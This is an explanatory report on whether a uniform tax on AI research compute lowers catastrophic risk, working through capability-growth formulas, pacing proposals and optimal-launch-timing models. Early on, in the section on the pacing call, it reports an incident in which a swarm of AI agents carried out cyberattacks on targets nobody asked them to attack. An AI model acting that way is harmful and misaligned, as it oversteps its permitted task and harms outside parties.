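# Does a tax that slows every AI developer lower catastrophic risk if safety knowledge keeps growing?

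## What a tax that slows every developer could do to risk

A uniform tax on artificial intelligence (AI) is one that slows every AI developer in the same proportion. The natural thing to tax is compute, meaning the specialised chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train AI systems and run the experiments that lead to better ones. When research compute costs more, developers use less of it and reach each level of capability later, though the order in which they reach it stays the same.

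A tax that delays every developer may or may not lower the chance of catastrophe, depending largely on what happens to safety knowledge in the meantime. In most of the relevant models, catastrophe means something like an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Safety knowledge covers methods of alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), tools for interpretability (understanding what goes on inside a system), tests, and the institutions that monitor developers. Together, these make a system of a given capability less dangerous.

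### The call to pace the frontier

The idea of deliberately slowing AI gained support in September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for developers to improve their systems more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Two developments had persuaded Amodei. AI systems had begun to do a growing share of the work of building their successors, which sped up progress from about the summer of 2026. And in an incident involving the companies OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei argues that if slowing down gave the world "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability, and if developers used that time to advance alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

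Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that other heads of American AI companies, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies.

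Under pacing, as Amodei uses the term, companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The essay sets out three steps: evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, limits on the rate of progress that companies and governments in democratic countries agree among themselves, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. The November 2026 follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines legislation that includes speed limits. A tax is another possible way to pace development. Most of the relevant formal models include a speed limit, a pause or a price of compute instead, so applying their results to a tax requires a further step of reasoning.

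### Two developers, one year later

Suppose developer A would reach some dangerous capability level in 24 months at full speed, and developer B in 27. A government then taxes research compute heavily enough to slow both to two thirds of that speed. A now reaches the level after 36 months and B after 40.5. The tax delays each by about a year, but A still gets there first, and B is still close enough behind to give A a reason to hurry.

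The extra year does not improve safety by itself. If A trains the same system with the same methods, runs the same tests and releases it under the same laws, that system is as dangerous in month 36 as it would have been in month 24. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, illustrates this with a driver who slows from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. The driver is still in danger, and Häggström's advice is to stop.

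The comparison works well if the driver's visibility will never improve, because driving at 50 km/h instead of 90 then only delays going over the edge. It works less well if the fog is lifting, because a slower car covers less ground before the driver can see better. Likewise, if the fog never lifts, a stopped car is safe only while it stays stopped. Anyone arguing for a slowdown or a halt therefore needs to explain what would improve in the meantime.

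People who favour pacing have described how slower development could reduce risk. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a post on the blog thezvi, reprints a list from Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, of what slower development would leave time for. It includes much better interpretability, independent auditors with practice at overseeing AI companies, a large effort to automate alignment research, stronger means of controlling AI systems, and deep investigations of individual incidents. Samuel Hammond, in the same collection, puts more stress on the gaps between successive models. Those gaps used to arise from ordinary human friction, and researchers used them to probe what a new model could do while the rest of society adapted. Hammond expects them to vanish once AI systems do all the research, and wants developers to create them artificially. A uniform tax would lengthen the gaps, but it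 would not require anyone to use them well.

Some things get worse during a delay. AI systems already in use keep running with whatever flaws they have, and the world stays exposed for longer to dangers unrelated to AI that a well-made AI might have helped to remove. A tax in one country also slows only the developers that country can reach, and those elsewhere gain on them, so a tax is uniform in the sense used here only if it binds all the serious contenders.

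### Hazard and probability

Economists compare gains and losses of this sort using the hazard, which is the rate per unit of time at which catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Cumulative hazard is the hazard added up over a period. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a simple example in which the hazard stays at 0.01, or 1 percent, a month for a year. The cumulative hazard is then 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent.

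The figure is a little below 12 percent because the catastrophe can happen only once. A world that faces a 1 percent chance in each of twelve months gets through all twelve with probability 0.99^12, or about 0.886. If we divide the months into shorter and shorter intervals, the chance of getting through approaches e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, and the probability of catastrophe approaches 1 − e^(−H).

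The probability of catastrophe and the cumulative hazard are nearly equal when the risk is small, but the hazard is much larger when the risk is large. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a 75 percent probability of catastrophe in a worked example of AI development at full speed. Gan's conversion turns this into a cumulative hazard of about 1.386. Halving that hazard lowers the probability to 50 percent, and halving it again lowers the probability to about 29 percent. Hazards from different months or sources can be added, so the models sum hazards and convert the total into a probability at the end.

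A fair comparison also follows development to the same capability level with and without the tax, however long each path takes. A comparison that covers only the next 24 months will favor the tax on A and B, because neither will have reached that level by then. But if the tax only delays a catastrophe from month 23 to month 35, the people alive in between gain a year, and the chance that it eventually happens is no lower.

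### State risk and step risk

Slowing down affects some dangers but not others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk in *Superintelligence* (2014), and EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* defines both terms. State risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it grows with the time spent there. Step risk, or transition risk, comes from moving into a new condition, and its total does not in general depend on how long the move takes.

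An old house with worn wiring has both a state risk and a step risk. The state risk is the danger of fire while a family lives with the old wires, which is about twelve times as great over a year as over a month. The step risk is the danger of replacing the wires, which depends on how many connections the electrician must handle and is much the same whether the job takes a week or a month. Putting the job off makes it safer only if the electrician learns something or buys a better tester in the meantime, and the risk of fire from the old wires continues until the job is done.

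Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks was first used to compare AI with other dangers. Asteroid strikes are the standard example of a state risk, because a hit becomes more likely the longer humanity goes without a defence. The step is the creation of the first superintelligent AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk? (2022)* explains that postponing superintelligence could make the step less dangerous by leaving more time for alignment research, but state risks would accumulate in the meantime and other risky technologies may arrive first. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom judged the state risks of waiting to be low relative to the step risk from AI. This was a big part of why he considered fast progress in computer hardware undesirable, a position close to the case for taxing compute.

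More recent models include a state risk from AI itself, which makes delay look less harmless. Gan defines state hazard as the danger from the mere presence of an AI system at a certain capability level. The longer people use the system, the more chances it has to do something its developers never intended. Step hazard arises when developers train a more capable model without knowing how it will behave, and its total depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. Fudenberg and Koh use state risk alone. In their model, the danger depends on how far the most capable system exceeds a safety threshold, which is the highest capability level that current safety knowledge makes safe. A system above the threshold stays dangerous even while all development is paused.

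Gan argues that in any slowdown, the same gain in capability takes more months, so state hazard builds up for longer while step hazard does not change. Gan does not study a tax, but the same reasoning applies to developer A. Suppose that before A reaches the dangerous level, state hazard averages 0.005 a month and step hazard totals 0.30. These numbers are invented, and they leave out whatever happens after A gets there.

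| Case | Months | State hazard | Step hazard | Cumulative hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 24 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 34% |
| Tax, no gain in safety knowledge from the extra time | 36 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 38% |
| Tax, extra safety knowledge removes a third of all hazard | 36 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 27% |

Without a gain in safety knowledge, the tax raises the hazard, because A's customers spend an extra year with imperfect systems. To break even, that year must produce enough knowledge to remove an eighth of the hazard. This fraction depends heavily on the mix of state and step hazard. If the whole 0.42 were state hazard, slowing down would raise it to 0.63, and the added knowledge would have to remove a third of that to break even. If it were all step hazard, waiting would not add to the hazard, and any improvement in safety knowledge would reduce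 it.

### Where the knowledge comes from

Some safety knowledge accumulates with time, because outside researchers, standards bodies and legislatures work at a pace that does not depend on how fast capability advances. This is calendar-driven safety progress, which economists call exogenous. Other safety knowledge comes from money and compute, as when a company moves chips from capability research to safety research. Some also comes from experience with stronger models, because certain failures appear only in systems capable enough to produce them.

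Whether a slowdown reduces risk depends on how safety knowledge grows. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety threshold rises at a constant rate whatever the firms do, so a slower race always gives safety a chance to catch up. In Gan's, safety knowledge grows only as fast as a laboratory's research makes it grow, so extra months without that research don't help. Amodei argues that calls for a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good answer for what they would do with the extra time. He compares studying the dangers of AI on the models of that period to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and considers the models of 2026 rich material. If he is right, a year's delay is worth more now than it was in 2023. But a tax would also postpone the stronger models from which researchers might learn even more.

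Informed people differ most over how much protection a year of slowdown yields. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland (2026) doubts that a year or two would be enough to work out with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping in the research. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei's claim is weaker than the one Lifland disputes, because a risk can be greatly reduced without becoming very small, but the two plainly assume different rates of safety progress. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard.

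### Lower risk and its price

Even if delay lowers the probability of catastrophe, whether the reduction is worth what is lost by delaying depends on values as well as on facts about AI. In one of Gan's calibrated scenarios, a laboratory that first puts all its compute into safety research and then resumes development faces an 8 percent probability of catastrophe, against 75 percent at full speed, but its customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years' services. Gan reports both figures without converting one into the other.

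Besides reducing services, a slowdown could delay medical cures. Amodei, who wants to slow down, also hopes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions a father who died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Delaying AI by a year would delay any cures it brings by a year, and some people would die before receiving them. For someone who cares mainly about people now alive, this is a strong reason for speed, as the *Superintelligence 27* notes point out. Someone who gives equal weight to all the future generations that a catastrophe would prevent could accept a long delay for a small fall in its probability, so these two people could disagree about the tax even if they agreed on every number in the table above.

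## How many months of delay a uniform tax buys

A uniform tax slows capability progress by leading developers to buy less research compute, but its effect weakens at each step. A developer that expects large profits from better AI may buy almost as much compute despite the tax. And a developer that loses half its research compute loses less than half its speed, because it can drop its least promising experiments first.

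### The capability law

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, links compute to speed with one equation:

dF/dt = φ(F)(xK)^ε

Here F is the capability level, K is a developer's total compute, and x is the share of that compute used for capability research. F runs from 0, for AI that automates software engineering, to 1, for AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. The takeoff period is the time F takes to go from 0 to 1.

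The function φ(F) is research productivity. It rises with capability because AI systems help build their successors, and Gan sets it ten times as high at the end of the takeoff period as at the start. The exponent ε is the research elasticity. With Gan's value of 0.5, a developer must quadruple its research compute to double its speed, and halving its research compute leaves it with 71 percent of its speed.

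Compute doubles every six months in this calibration, whatever the developer uses it for. At a constant research share, the term (xK)^ε therefore doubles every twelve months. Its monthly growth rate, which Gan calls γ, is (ln 2)/12, or about 0.058. A developer at full speed puts half its compute into research and gets through the takeoff period in 18 months. The 18-month figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumed the elasticity and the growth of compute without estimating them, so the results illustrate a scenario rather than forecast one.

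To find the arrival date, divide both sides of the law by φ(F) and add up from F = 0 to F = 1. The left side becomes the total amount of research that the takeoff period requires, which is the same for a fast developer and a slow one. The right side becomes (xK₀)^ε (e^(γT) − 1)/γ, where K₀ is the compute at the start and T is the arrival date. A developer at full speed, with research share x₀ and arrival date T₀, has to complete the same total. Setting the two equal gives

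e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε (e^(γT₀) − 1)

Suppose every developer halves its research compute. Since γ corresponds to a doubling every 12 months, e^(γT₀) is 2^(18/12), or about 2.83. The ratio x₀/x is 2, and its square root is about 1.41. The right side is then 1 + 1.41 × 1.83, or about 3.59, so T is 22.1 months, a delay of 4.1 months. The order of the developers stays the same, because a later date at full speed always gives a later date after the cut.

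Four months is probably much less than most people would guess. If speed fell in proportion to compute, and compute did not grow, the same cut would double the takeoff period to 36 months. Diminishing returns to research compute reduce that to 25.5 months, and growth in compute reduces it to 22.1.

### From a tax rate to a date

Gan obtains the 22.1 months from a cut in the research share, not from a tax. Getting to a tax rate takes an assumption that is not Gan's: that demand for research compute is unit-elastic, meaning that developers spend the same total on it whatever it costs. Suppose also that sellers do not lower their own prices when the tax arrives. A tax of 100 percent then doubles the price, developers buy half as much, and arrival moves from month 18 to month 22.1. On the same assumptions, other rates give these dates:

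| Tax on research compute | Research compute that remains | Arrival (month) | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 18.0 | 0 |
| 25% | 80% | 19.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 67% | 20.3 | 2.3 |
| 100% | 50% | 22.1 | 4.1 |
| 300% | 25% | 26.6 | 8.6 |
| 900% | 10% | 33.1 | 15.1 |

To cause a full year of delay, the tax would have to cut research compute by about 85 percent, which would require a rate of about 550 percent.

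These figures also assume that the tax falls only on capability research, so developers can move their chips to serving customers. A tax on all compute would slow capability progress too, but it would also make safety research and ordinary services more expensive.

### How growing compute erodes a fixed tax

Under this law, a constant tax of 100 percent delays a developer by at most six months, however long the takeoff period lasts. The tax halves the developer's research compute, and compute doubles every six months, so the developer always has as much as it would have had six months earlier without the tax. Each further halving adds at most six more months of delay.

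Most of the delay also comes early, when systems are less capable. At full speed, a developer reaches the halfway point of the capability index after about 15 months and covers the second half in 2.9. With half the research compute, it reaches the halfway point 3.7 months later and covers the second half in 3.3 months, so about nine tenths of the delay comes before the halfway point. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project objects for this reason to any rule that holds research at a constant share of compute. Its forecasters would rather have the extra time late in the takeoff period, when going too fast is more dangerous and AI systems can help more with alignment.

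A rising tax would do better. To hold research compute at its starting level while total compute kept doubling, a government would have to make the price double every six months, assuming unit-elastic demand. That means a tax of 100 percent in month 6, 300 percent in month 12 and 3,100 percent in month 30. Arrival would move to about month 32, and the second half of the index would take 7.6 months instead of 2.9. A legislature seems unlikely to pass that schedule, but any tax that rose more slowly would let research compute grow.

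Rising demand for compute can also weaken a tax's effect. As algorithms improve, each unit of compute becomes more valuable to developers, so they will pay more for it. felipecalerof's blog post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* describes this as both a strength and a weakness of taxes. Because developers can pay more, less pressure builds up than under a fixed cap, but the tax slows them less unless the government keeps raising the rate.

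That pressure comes from what felipecalerof calls an overhang. Chips and algorithms keep improving while a rule holds back capability, and developers can use the accumulated improvements once the rule ends. Under Gan's law, a developer that stopped all capability research for the first six months of the takeoff period would finish only 2.4 months late, because it would resume with twice the compute. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies the same law to a pause agreed between two countries. The country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months two years into it.

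The effect of a long, heavy tax might erode less than this. Under the law, compute grows at the same rate whatever happens to research, but felipecalerof points out that years of weaker demand could slow the chip industry, since chipmakers improve their products largely through volume and practice. A shortage of compute would also limit the overhang. The size of these effects depends on the economics of the chip industry, and felipecalerof is not confident about any of them.

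### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted to improve alignment and protection against theft of the model before going further, and no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

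The next day, Lifland published the AI Futures Project's estimate of the effect. The forecasters ran the delay through their model of AI progress and found that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The number is so small mainly because Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research. Its staff and AI systems can spend the six weeks running experiments and improving algorithms, and the run that starts in January will benefit from what they find. Final training runs also use only about 10 percent of research and development compute, according to felipecalerof, though this figure rests mostly on an estimate for one company in one year.

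Even a complete six-week halt in capability research might delay a developer by less than six weeks. Under the law in Gan's papers, a developer that halted at the start of the takeoff period would reach the end of it about 15 days late. The same halt just before the end would delay the developer by the full six weeks, because there would be no time left to catch up.

A small restriction that stays in place can cause more delay than a large one imposed once. Amodei also proposed a waiting period, during which a developer may not use a new frontier model to help build later ones, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. Lifland expects that a 14-day wait, if kept up throughout takeoff, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and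 Bostock (2026) used the same group's takeoff model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They explain that the delay is limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. A tax on research compute would also stay in place, but it would slow experiments as well as the use of new models.

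Delaying one developer can gain less time than delaying all of them equally. In the earlier example, developers A and B were due to reach a dangerous capability level in months 24 and 27. If only A waits a year, B gets there first, and the first arrival is delayed by three months, whereas the tax on both moved it to month 36. B may also change its speed when A slows down, so the gain from A's restraint could be larger or smaller than three months.

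However, Anthropic did more than wait. RogerDearnaley, replying to StanislavKrym, points out that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to alignment and safety. A tax would not make a developer move its researchers this way.

### Proposals that would slow every developer

The AI Futures Project sets out four options for the US government. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers. The second is to fix minimum shares, for example 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research whose results and code the company publishes, leaving 5 percent for capability research. The third is to let companies use AI in their research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The fourth is to cap risk, for example at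 a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe a month, with independent assessors estimating how much risk each company creates. The group thinks the cap would be the best option if done well, but it would take the most preparation and depends on subjective judgments.

The four do not include a tax, though the group lists taxes and subsidies as one mechanism a government could use. Minimum shares are the closest to a tax in their effect. The forecasters assume that published safety research would also help capability research, by about as much as another 5 percent of compute would. Capability research would then have the equivalent of 10 percent of compute, a fifth of its full-speed share in Gan's calibration. With that share, the arrival formula moves the date from month 18 to about month 28. If demand is unit-elastic, a tax would have to be 400 percent to cause the same delay. Minimum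 shares would also support a great deal of safety research, whereas a tax would do so only if the government spent the revenue on it.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a more recent paper by two members of the group (Larsen and Dean, 2026), proposes capping capability research at 15 percent of each company's compute from January 2027. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this would delay the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. The company in their example starts at 64 percent. For a cut from 64 to 15 percent, Gan's formula gives a delay of about nine months, which is fairly close given that the formula covers only the takeoff period and rests on different assumptions.

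Larsen and Dean also describe how to check compliance. Each company would log every job that runs on its chips, classify the jobs by whether they advance capability, and publish the totals after an independent auditor verifies them. A tax authority would need much the same records. Without them, a company could avoid the tax by reporting research as work for customers, a problem that felipecalerof also raises.

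According to elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, compute caps slow progress immediately, while deployment lags, which limit which models may assist research, do more over the long term. They think a combination would be best if politics allowed it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that developers agree not to train any model whose perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls below a common limit until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help, but less than other proposals, partly because developers could game the measure.

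Taxes have a larger role in felipecalerof's plan, which includes two. The better known is probably the capability-gated deployment tax, whose rate rises with the capability of the AI system a customer uses. It is meant to slow job losses. It would slow research only indirectly, by reducing the revenue AI companies can reinvest, and customers could avoid a high rate by running freely available models on their own machines.

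The plan would slow research directly through a progressive tax on research compute, with a hard cap on each company's total and a separate cap on single training runs. Companies that showed they could manage faster progress safely would get a higher cap. The tax would start above a threshold and fall most heavily on the companies that use the most compute, so it would not be uniform. Smaller developers would catch up, leaving the leader less room to slow down later.

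All of these rules delay AI less if they apply in only one country. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted, so domestic measures can delay it by at most about a year, whereas an international agreement could delay it by years or even decades. The group's long-term plan would put off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios's *First look* (2026).

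### The price is fixed and the delay is not

With a tax, the government sets a price and developers choose how much compute to buy at that price. The length of the delay depends on how strongly they respond, and there is no past behaviour during a takeoff from which to estimate that response. If demand is half as responsive as in the table above, with an elasticity of 0.5, a 100 percent tax delays development by 2.0 months instead of 4.1. With an elasticity of 2, the delay is 8.6 months. A developer that believes the winner will take most of the market would probably respond little to the tax.

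A cap sets the quantity of compute directly, which removes the uncertainty about how developers would respond to a tax. The length of the delay is still uncertain, because it also depends on how productive that compute is. If the research elasticity were 0.25 instead of 0.5, halving research compute would cause a delay of 2.6 months, and if it were 1, the delay would be 5.4 months.

felipecalerof argues that a cap is better where harm jumps sharply past some point, and a tax where harm grows smoothly. The plan therefore relies on caps against misalignment and catastrophic misuse, and on the research tax for broader harms to which society needs time to adapt. Taxes have real advantages: a government knows roughly what it is costing the industry, and the most valuable uses of compute can continue. But the research that a company values most may be the research that speeds up AI the most, and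 a tax would price that out last.

A government could raise the rate whenever capability advanced faster than it wanted, much as the AI Futures Project would adjust its minimum shares based on regular measurements. It would have to act quickly, because in Gan's calibration capability moves through the second half of its index in about three months, and a yearly review of the tax could miss that period entirely. felipecalerof suggests automatic triggers, or a schedule set in advance that tightens unless someone overrides it.

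## One decision-maker waiting for the risk to fall

Suppose a single decision-maker controls when the world launches superintelligence. Safety knowledge grows over time, so each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but each year also carries a background risk that something else goes wrong first. Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) calculates how long to wait. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) replaces Binder's background risk with people's ordinary risk of dying, which makes the best wait much shorter. Neither paper models a tax, but a tax delays the launch, so we can use the same mathematics to work out when that helps.

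### Binder's stopping rule

In Binder's model, superintelligence either goes well, which ends all other dangers for good, or causes extinction. The decision-maker wants only to maximise the chance that it goes well. The launch risk is a step risk that starts at R₀ and falls at a continuous rate c, so after t years it is R = R₀e^(−ct). Meanwhile the world faces a state risk of b a year from dangers such as nuclear war or engineered diseases, and gets through t years of waiting with probability e^(−bt). The chance of a good outcome is therefore

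W(t) = e^(−bt) × (1 − R₀e^(−ct))

Waiting a little longer has a cost and a benefit. Background dangers may destroy a world in which the launch would have succeeded, which costs b(1 − R) a year. Safety progress turns some failed launches into successful ones, which gains cR a year. Waiting pays as long as the gain is larger, and the two are equal when

R = b/(b + c)

The decision-maker should launch once the risk has fallen to that threshold. Setting R₀e^(−ct) equal to it and solving for t gives a wait of

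t* = ln[R₀(b + c)/b]/c

or no wait at all if the risk starts at or below the threshold. This agrees with the condition in Binder's post, which is that the chance of a successful launch should be growing, in proportion, exactly as fast as the background danger. In Binder's main example, launch risk falls by 10 percent a year and the background danger is 0.1 percent a year, so the threshold is about 1 percent.

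Here is the rule at work for a launch risk that starts at 50 percent and a background danger of 1 percent a year:

| Rate of safety progress (c) | Launch when risk reaches | Best wait | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 0 years | 50% |
| 5% | 17% | 22 years | 67% |
| 20% | 5% | 12 years | 85% |
| 100% | 1% | 4 years | 95% |

The best wait is longest when safety progress is moderate. At 1 percent a year, progress only just offsets the background danger, so waiting gains nothing. At 100 percent, the launch risk falls by almost two thirds every year, so there is soon little risk left to remove by waiting longer. With these starting values, the wait peaks at about 23 years, when c is a little over 3 percent.

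A month of delay can be worth a lot even when the best wait is short. Under the assumptions of the previous section, a 100 percent tax on research compute delays development by 4.1 months. If the launch would otherwise happen today at 50 percent risk, that delay leaves the chance of a good outcome at 50 percent when c is 1 percent, but raises it to 50.7 percent when c is 5 percent and to 64 percent when c is 100 percent. The gain in the last case is nearly as large as the gain from the whole 22-year wait when c is 5 percent. The tax raises the total danger only if the risk at the untaxed launch would already have been below the threshold, or if the delay continues long after the risk falls to that level.

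Binder also points out that a government worried mainly about its own survival has a larger b than humanity does, so it will accept more risk. With c at 10 percent and b at 1 percent, it would launch at a risk of about 9 percent, whereas humanity as a whole should wait until the risk falls to 1 percent. Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique could backfire by tempting such a government to launch. This effect is probably weaker than it sounds, because the government might have launched soon anyway. If the technique cut the risk from 12 percent to 8, the government would launch immediately, but without the technique it would have launched about three years later, at a risk of 9 percent.

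### Ordinary deaths as the background danger

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day, most from diseases and ageing that superintelligence might cure. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

The average person alive today has about 40 years left, so Bostrom sets the yearly risk of death before the launch, m₀, at 1/40, or 2.5 percent. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, m₁, which is about 1/1,400 a year and means a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that AI kills everyone. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97 percent.

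Many readers found this figure appalling. Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the share of humanity that dies, and a commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that the same calculation would favour killing 97 percent of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the calculation shows only that life expectancy rises, not that the risk is acceptable, and that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology advance. His reply is fair about the 97 percent, since later versions of the model include more of what people care about. But risks that most people would find very high also count as acceptable in those versions.

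When the decision-maker can choose a date, the launch risk starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed fraction g each year, which is a continuous rate of r = −ln(1 − g). Bostrom maximises the expected years of life remaining, and the best wait is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

This is Binder's rule with ordinary mortality as the background danger, except that it includes m₁ to account for the few deaths that continue after a success. The table gives Bostrom's best delays and the risk at which to launch according to the formula.

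| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch when risk reaches | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | none | none | 17 years |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
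| 99% | 0.5% | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31. A commenter who reran the model found the misprint, and the formula confirms the correction.)

The best delay is again longest at intermediate rates of progress. With a starting risk of 50 percent, it is zero at 1 percent a year, more than nine years at 10 percent, and about one year at 99 percent. When progress is slow, the risk remaining at the best launch date is very large. A commenter calculated that it is still 32 percent when the starting risk is 50 percent and progress is 5 percent a year.

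### Leaving out future people

Counting only people now alive makes the best wait before launch much shorter. Suppose the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. With Bostrom's mortality rate of 2.5 percent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years, and the risk at launch is 19 percent. Someone who cares only whether humanity survives would replace the mortality rate with the yearly danger of extinction during the wait. With Binder's figure of 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is about 38 years, and the risk at launch is below 1 percent. Safety progress is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from whose deaths count against waiting.

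Jan Kulveit objected to the premise on the grounds that even people now alive want things that a sum of life-years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children or a world that does not end. Another commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality, and considered it no better a guide for society than a sociopath's goals. Bostrom replied that they would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it is worth working out because it may be part of a more plausible view. They added that governments in practice spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in future millennia. Bostrom leaves an analysis that gives weight to future generations for later work.

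Even a modest concern for future generations makes the best wait much longer. The commenter who found the misprint asked what would happen if people gave up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and by the formula the risk at launch falls from 19 percent to about 6 percent. In every case in Bostrom's table where safety improves at all, this sacrifice adds at least four years to the delay. The case for an early launch therefore depends on giving future people almost no weight, a view few people hold on reflection.

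### How the value of a long life changes the delay

Some readers suspected that the result depended mostly on the figure of 1,400 years. Bostrom agreed that the figure was somewhat arbitrary, but it hardly affects the timing. If a successful launch ended death altogether, the best wait in the 9.4-year case would be 9.1 years. It matters more whether the gain in lifespan is radical. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same formula would give a wait of nearly 20 years.

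Bostrom then changes how much people value those extra years. The first change is a discount rate of 3 percent, so that a year of life counts for less the further off it is. The second makes life after a successful launch twice as good as life now. The third makes each additional year worth somewhat less to someone who already expects many. The changes build on one another, and for a starting risk of 50 percent the best delays are:

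| Yearly fall in launch risk | Basic model | With discounting | And life twice as good | And extra years worth less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | 142 years | none | 1.9 years |
| 1% | none | 29 years | none | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting the future lengthens the delay because most of the benefit lies centuries away, while the risk of dying at the launch is near. A better life after the launch shortens the delay because waiting postpones that life. These judgments matter a lot when safety improves slowly, but when it improves fast, at 50 percent a year, someone who cares about the distant future and someone who does not would pick nearly the same date.

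The best date also depends on a person's age and health. In the basic model, where the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, someone who expects to live another 10 years should want to wait about four months, and someone who expects another 60 should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the launch forward, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He also describes, but rejects, the view that a life is complete at about 70 and further years add little to it, which would delay the launch.

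The wait given by the formula depends on the current risk, so after a year of progress the remaining wait is a year shorter. Contrary to one commenter's worry, a decision-maker who cared only about the living could therefore rerun the model every year without postponing the launch forever. Bostrom does see two ways people could keep putting off the date. They may dread an immediate danger far more than a distant one, or those in charge may always be of an age at which waiting is in their own interest.

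### Medicine that does not need superintelligence

If the main harm of waiting is that people die of ordinary causes in the meantime, anything that makes people live longer reduces that harm. Doubling the remaining life expectancy from 40 to 80 years lengthens the 9.4-year wait to about 15. In a more dramatic example from Bostrom, people become confident that medicine will cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. Launching 50 years from now would then mean no more deaths among people alive today than a wait of less than 10 years does at present.

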